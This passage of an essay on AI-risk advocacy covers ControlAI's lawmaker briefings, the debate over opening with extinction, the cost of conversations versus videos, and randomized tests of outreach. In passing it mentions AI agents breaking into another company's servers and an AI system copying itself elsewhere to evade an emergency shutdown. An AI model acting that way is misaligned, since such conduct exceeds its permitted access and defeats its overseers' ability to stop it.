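The success rate has risen from the one in three given in an earlier ControlAI report, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Better briefings may explain the rise, but earlier signatures may also have made later ones easier to get. García Martínez, who leads the briefings, says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win over. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and signing looked less risky.

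Staffers and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, although the wording makes the statement easier to sign than that word suggests. It opens with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. Signatories then state that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. An MP could sign because she worries about security and wants the promise kept, without having a view on extinction.

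After a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", García Martínez began mentioning possible next steps earlier in meetings. She also advises saying when a question is outside one's expertise, since lawmakers meet confident people all day. When an MP offers coffee, she accepts even if the queue is long, because a colleague pointed out that visitors who rush through their talking points seem to want only a sale.

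Legislators also pay attention to what their voters think. PauseAI's organisers say that a member of the European Parliament agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 but told them she couldn't act without public support. But emails alone have done little so far. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza estimates that these directly produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent. Some of the emails may have helped indirectly by making MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

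### Whether to say extinction first

Soares thinks that people who fear extinction should say so plainly, above all to politicians. He made the case in 2025 in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he is president.)

Soares's best argument is that listeners notice when a request doesn't match the fear behind it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. People who believed that everyone might die would hardly ask for that, he says. Soares had urged the bill's drafters to say openly that AI could kill everyone. He thinks politicians saw the bill as ordinary regulation of a young industry, and so objected that it would help China or protect big companies from competition.

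A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares admits that the veto fits both accounts.

Soares also cites the response to his book. MIRI asked seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five sent strong praise. But praising a book is much less risky than voting for a ban, and Soares says members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so in public.

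The best argument for starting with nearer harms is that a campaign needs a majority to support its policy, but the people in that majority don't need to share a reason. Jobs and children came above extinction in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, and the New York canvasser thought people would lose heart if they heard that everyone might die soon. Nearer harms also bring in people who wouldn't watch a video about superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes Janet Oganah, who makes videos about AI and work for an audience that is about 70% women, many of them in Africa and its diaspora.

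A coalition like that can split. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. The New York canvasser expects that a complete halt to AI would now cause a recession, which would set members worried about their jobs against those worried about extinction.

Some of the disagreement is about tone. Soares says that by courage he means the content of a message, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash. In the online discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a commenter noticed that good blunt statements, unlike "we can all agree", leave the listener free to disagree. Research on reactance supports that distinction. The same research counts against one of Soares's suggestions, asking a dismissive person what she thinks she knows that the Nobel laureates don't.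 The nurse would probably hear that as an order to defer.

MIRI took its approach to the public in November 2026 with *Do not accept*, a campaign with a film and a website. The site presents AI companies' plans as terms and conditions, including "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone." The line "You don't have to accept this" follows each one. Like the "Truth" campaign against smoking, it seems intended to make an industry the target of people's dislike of pressure.

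In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) objected that the campaign never defines superintelligence and that the film doesn't explain why superintelligence would threaten anyone. Viewers already agree that extinction would be bad, and making them feel this does not connect it to AI. Another user replied that *The Terminator* has made the connection familiar, and that many people respond better when emotion comes before argument. In the chatbot experiments, facts changed opinions more than stories did, which supports rcc's objection. But the participants were paid to stay, whereas a cinema advertisement has to interest people before it can inform them. The website does give visitors evidence, beginning with the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's servers.

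An experiment could test which strategy works better by varying the opening and the request. Volunteers would open with either extinction or jobs, then ask for either annual safety reports or an international halt to superintelligence. If Soares is right, opening with extinction should help most when the request is for a halt, because someone who has heard only about jobs has little reason to accept the sacrifices a halt requires. Support should also hold up better when people later hear that China would gain an advantage. If the other side is right, people who hear the blunt opening should stop listening within the first minute and remain unpersuaded, whatever the request.

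The volunteers would have to count everyone they approached, since people who walk away are part of the result. The blunt opening might also win less support for reports but more for a halt, in which case the choice of opening would depend on which policy the campaign wants. A single experiment would still not measure the reputation for straight talk that MIRI hopes to build. In exchange for that reputation, MIRI accepts that officials may discount what it says or stop inviting it in the short term.

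### A conversation or a video

Videos reach far more people than stalls do, especially when a popular creator makes them. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. MIRI has the impression that people are more receptive when they hear about the problem through channels they already trust. But a creator's audience also hears the creator's opinion. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, told the newspaper he leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us.

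A campaign can compare the two methods by what it pays for each person whose view is still different months later:

cost per lasting change = cost per person reached ÷ (immediate effect × retention)

The figures below are illustrative. A ten-minute conversation costs $10, because a volunteer can hold three an hour and the group values an hour of time, training and supervision at $30. Each conversation raises belief in the danger by 5 percentage points, and half of that gain lasts. The initial gain is about what the best doorstep conversations on immigration would produce where opinion is evenly split.

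The ten-minute video costs $100,000, and a million people start watching it. The average viewer watches a third of it, the share that Austin and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, assumed for most channels. The video raises belief by 1 point, and a fifth of that increase lasts. In the last column, the group has to buy its audience. Austin and Abramovitch estimate that a dollar of YouTube promotion buys about eight minutes of viewing, which adds roughly 40 cents per viewer.

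| | Conversation | Video on a popular channel | Video with a bought audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person reached | $10 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Immediate effect | 5 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Retention | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Lasting changes per 1,000 people | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost per lasting change | $400 | $50 | $250 |

On these numbers, the video costs less per change than a conversation, even if the conversation's whole effect lasts. Each change through conversation would then cost $200, four times as much as with the video on a popular channel.

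The result depends on the video's immediate effect, which is the least certain figure and could be close to zero. People choose what they watch, so many viewers of a video about AI risk may already be worried, and others click away. On a popular channel, the video breaks even with the conversation if it changes one viewer in 800 (0.125 percentage points). If the campaign pays for the audience, the video has to change about one in 160. A reliable test for an effect as small as one in 800 would need about 2.5 million people in each group, which no campaign could manage. Testing whether the effect is anywhere near 1 percentage point would take about 39,000 per group.

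Conversations cost less if volunteers would not otherwise have used the time to earn or raise money for the cause. Each conversation might then cost the group only $1, for leaflets and training, and each lasting change would cost $40. But the group would run short of hours instead of money. Matching the 2,000 lasting changes from one successful video would take 80,000 conversations, or about 27,000 volunteer hours.

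Real costs are also hard to determine. Austin and Abramovitch adjusted each channel's viewing time for the quality of its audience and message, which are matters of opinion. One creator replied that his short videos delivered 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not the 18 they had listed. View counts are also weak evidence of what viewers believe. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told an audience of creators that one of his videos had done poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then drew 10 million views, which shows that the new title got people to click.

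The goal in the calculation is a changed belief. A campaign that wants people to call legislators should use the same formula but count calls instead. The result may differ because a volunteer can stay with someone while they make the call.

### What to ask people for

Most Americans already support safety rules, so a campaign that asks only for agreement gains little. It needs to name a measure and something people can do about it.

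The conservatives in Engagious's focus groups disliked "more regulation". Specific measures have an advantage because voters can picture the power being proposed and decide whether the government should have it. In March 2026, for example, British MPs proposed an amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to lgonza, 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru signed it.

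A popular measure may still do little to reduce the danger. An emergency shutdown, for example, is useless against a system that has already copied itself elsewhere. García Martínez advises deciding in advance which parts of a policy are essential and which the campaign can concede. A group that fears loss of control might negotiate over the exact definition of an emergency but insist on the power to act before one begins.

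That spring, a British volunteer could have said:

> Eleven MPs want ministers to be able to shut down an AI system in an emergency. I don't think your MP has taken a position yet. If you like the idea, you could email her tonight and say why. It's up to you.

The request specifies a measure, a person and an evening, and it leaves the choice to the listener. The volunteer would have to check the MP's record before asking.

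The hardest part is giving people a reason to think the action will work. If it takes 1,000 emails to win one signature, the volunteer can't honestly say that one email will change an MP's mind. He can say that few people write, that a personal letter counts for more than a form letter, and that the MP's office will notice if twenty arrive in a week. A letter also puts a warning on record, and Wiblin says politicians fear being blamed for a disaster after somebody warned them.

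On its website, MIRI asks people to pledge to march in Washington only if 100,000 others do the same. This addresses the objection that one person makes no difference, since nobody who signs has to fear marching alone. But the largest AI safety protest so far drew about 300 people. If supporters think 100,000 is out of reach, they may see no point in pledging, and a series of marches with lower thresholds might draw more of them. The petition on *Do not accept* lets people tell AI companies that they refuse the terms, but it doesn't name a law or legislator, so signers can't tell what should happen next.

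### Testing outreach cheaply

Groups that already send emails and run stalls can test different versions of them at almost no extra cost. They need to assign people to versions at random, choose one outcome to measure before they start, and count everyone they assigned, including people who walked away.

A mailing list is the easiest place to start testing messages. ControlAI has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. It could send a random half of its British subscribers an email that explains the danger, send the other half one that helps them plan when to write to their MP, and count the letters from each group. If 5% would write anyway, about 8,000 people in each group are enough to detect a rise to 6%.

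A volunteer at a stall can compare two openings by carrying a shuffled pack of cards, half marked "question" and half marked "warning". He draws a card before he approaches each person and opens with a question or a warning to match. If he drew it afterwards, he might save the warning for people who looked friendly. He records whether each person stopped and whether they signed, and asks those who are willing for a phone number so that someone else can send them two survey questions a month later. He should try equally hard to get numbers from both groups, because the survey results can be misleading if one opening makes people more willing to give their number.

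Small groups will struggle to get enough people. The table assumes that about half of those approached would sign or agree in either case, and that the group wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

| Difference between the two versions | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 175 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |

Most differences between scripts are probably 5 points or less. One local chapter can't quickly approach the 3,140 people needed to detect a 5-point difference, but ten chapters using the same cards and the same two scripts would need only 314 each. PauseAI has volunteers in dozens of cities, so it could organise this. Each chapter should run both scripts, because otherwise a difference between people in Boise and Brooklyn could be mistaken for a difference between the scripts.

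A group can test films and billboards by randomising where they appear. MIRI, which plans to show its film in cinemas, could list 40 similar towns, toss a coin to decide whether each one gets the film, and compare how many people per thousand sign the petition in the two groups of towns. That would measure how well the film recruits, but not whether it changes the minds of people who don't sign.

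Lobbyists can't meet every legislator at once, so they can test their briefings fairly by randomizing who is invited first. ControlAI could list 200 legislators it has never contacted, invite a random 100 this spring, and invite the rest in autumn. Before sending the autumn invitations, it would compare how many in each group had publicly backed the policy, including those who never answered. If 15 of the invited legislators and 3 of the others had done so, chance would be an unlikely explanation. ControlAI could also settle part of the argument about directness by mentioning extinction in the subject line of a random half of the invitations and AI security in the rest. The main weakness is that legislators talk to each other. A member who signs in April may persuade a colleague on the autumn list, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were.
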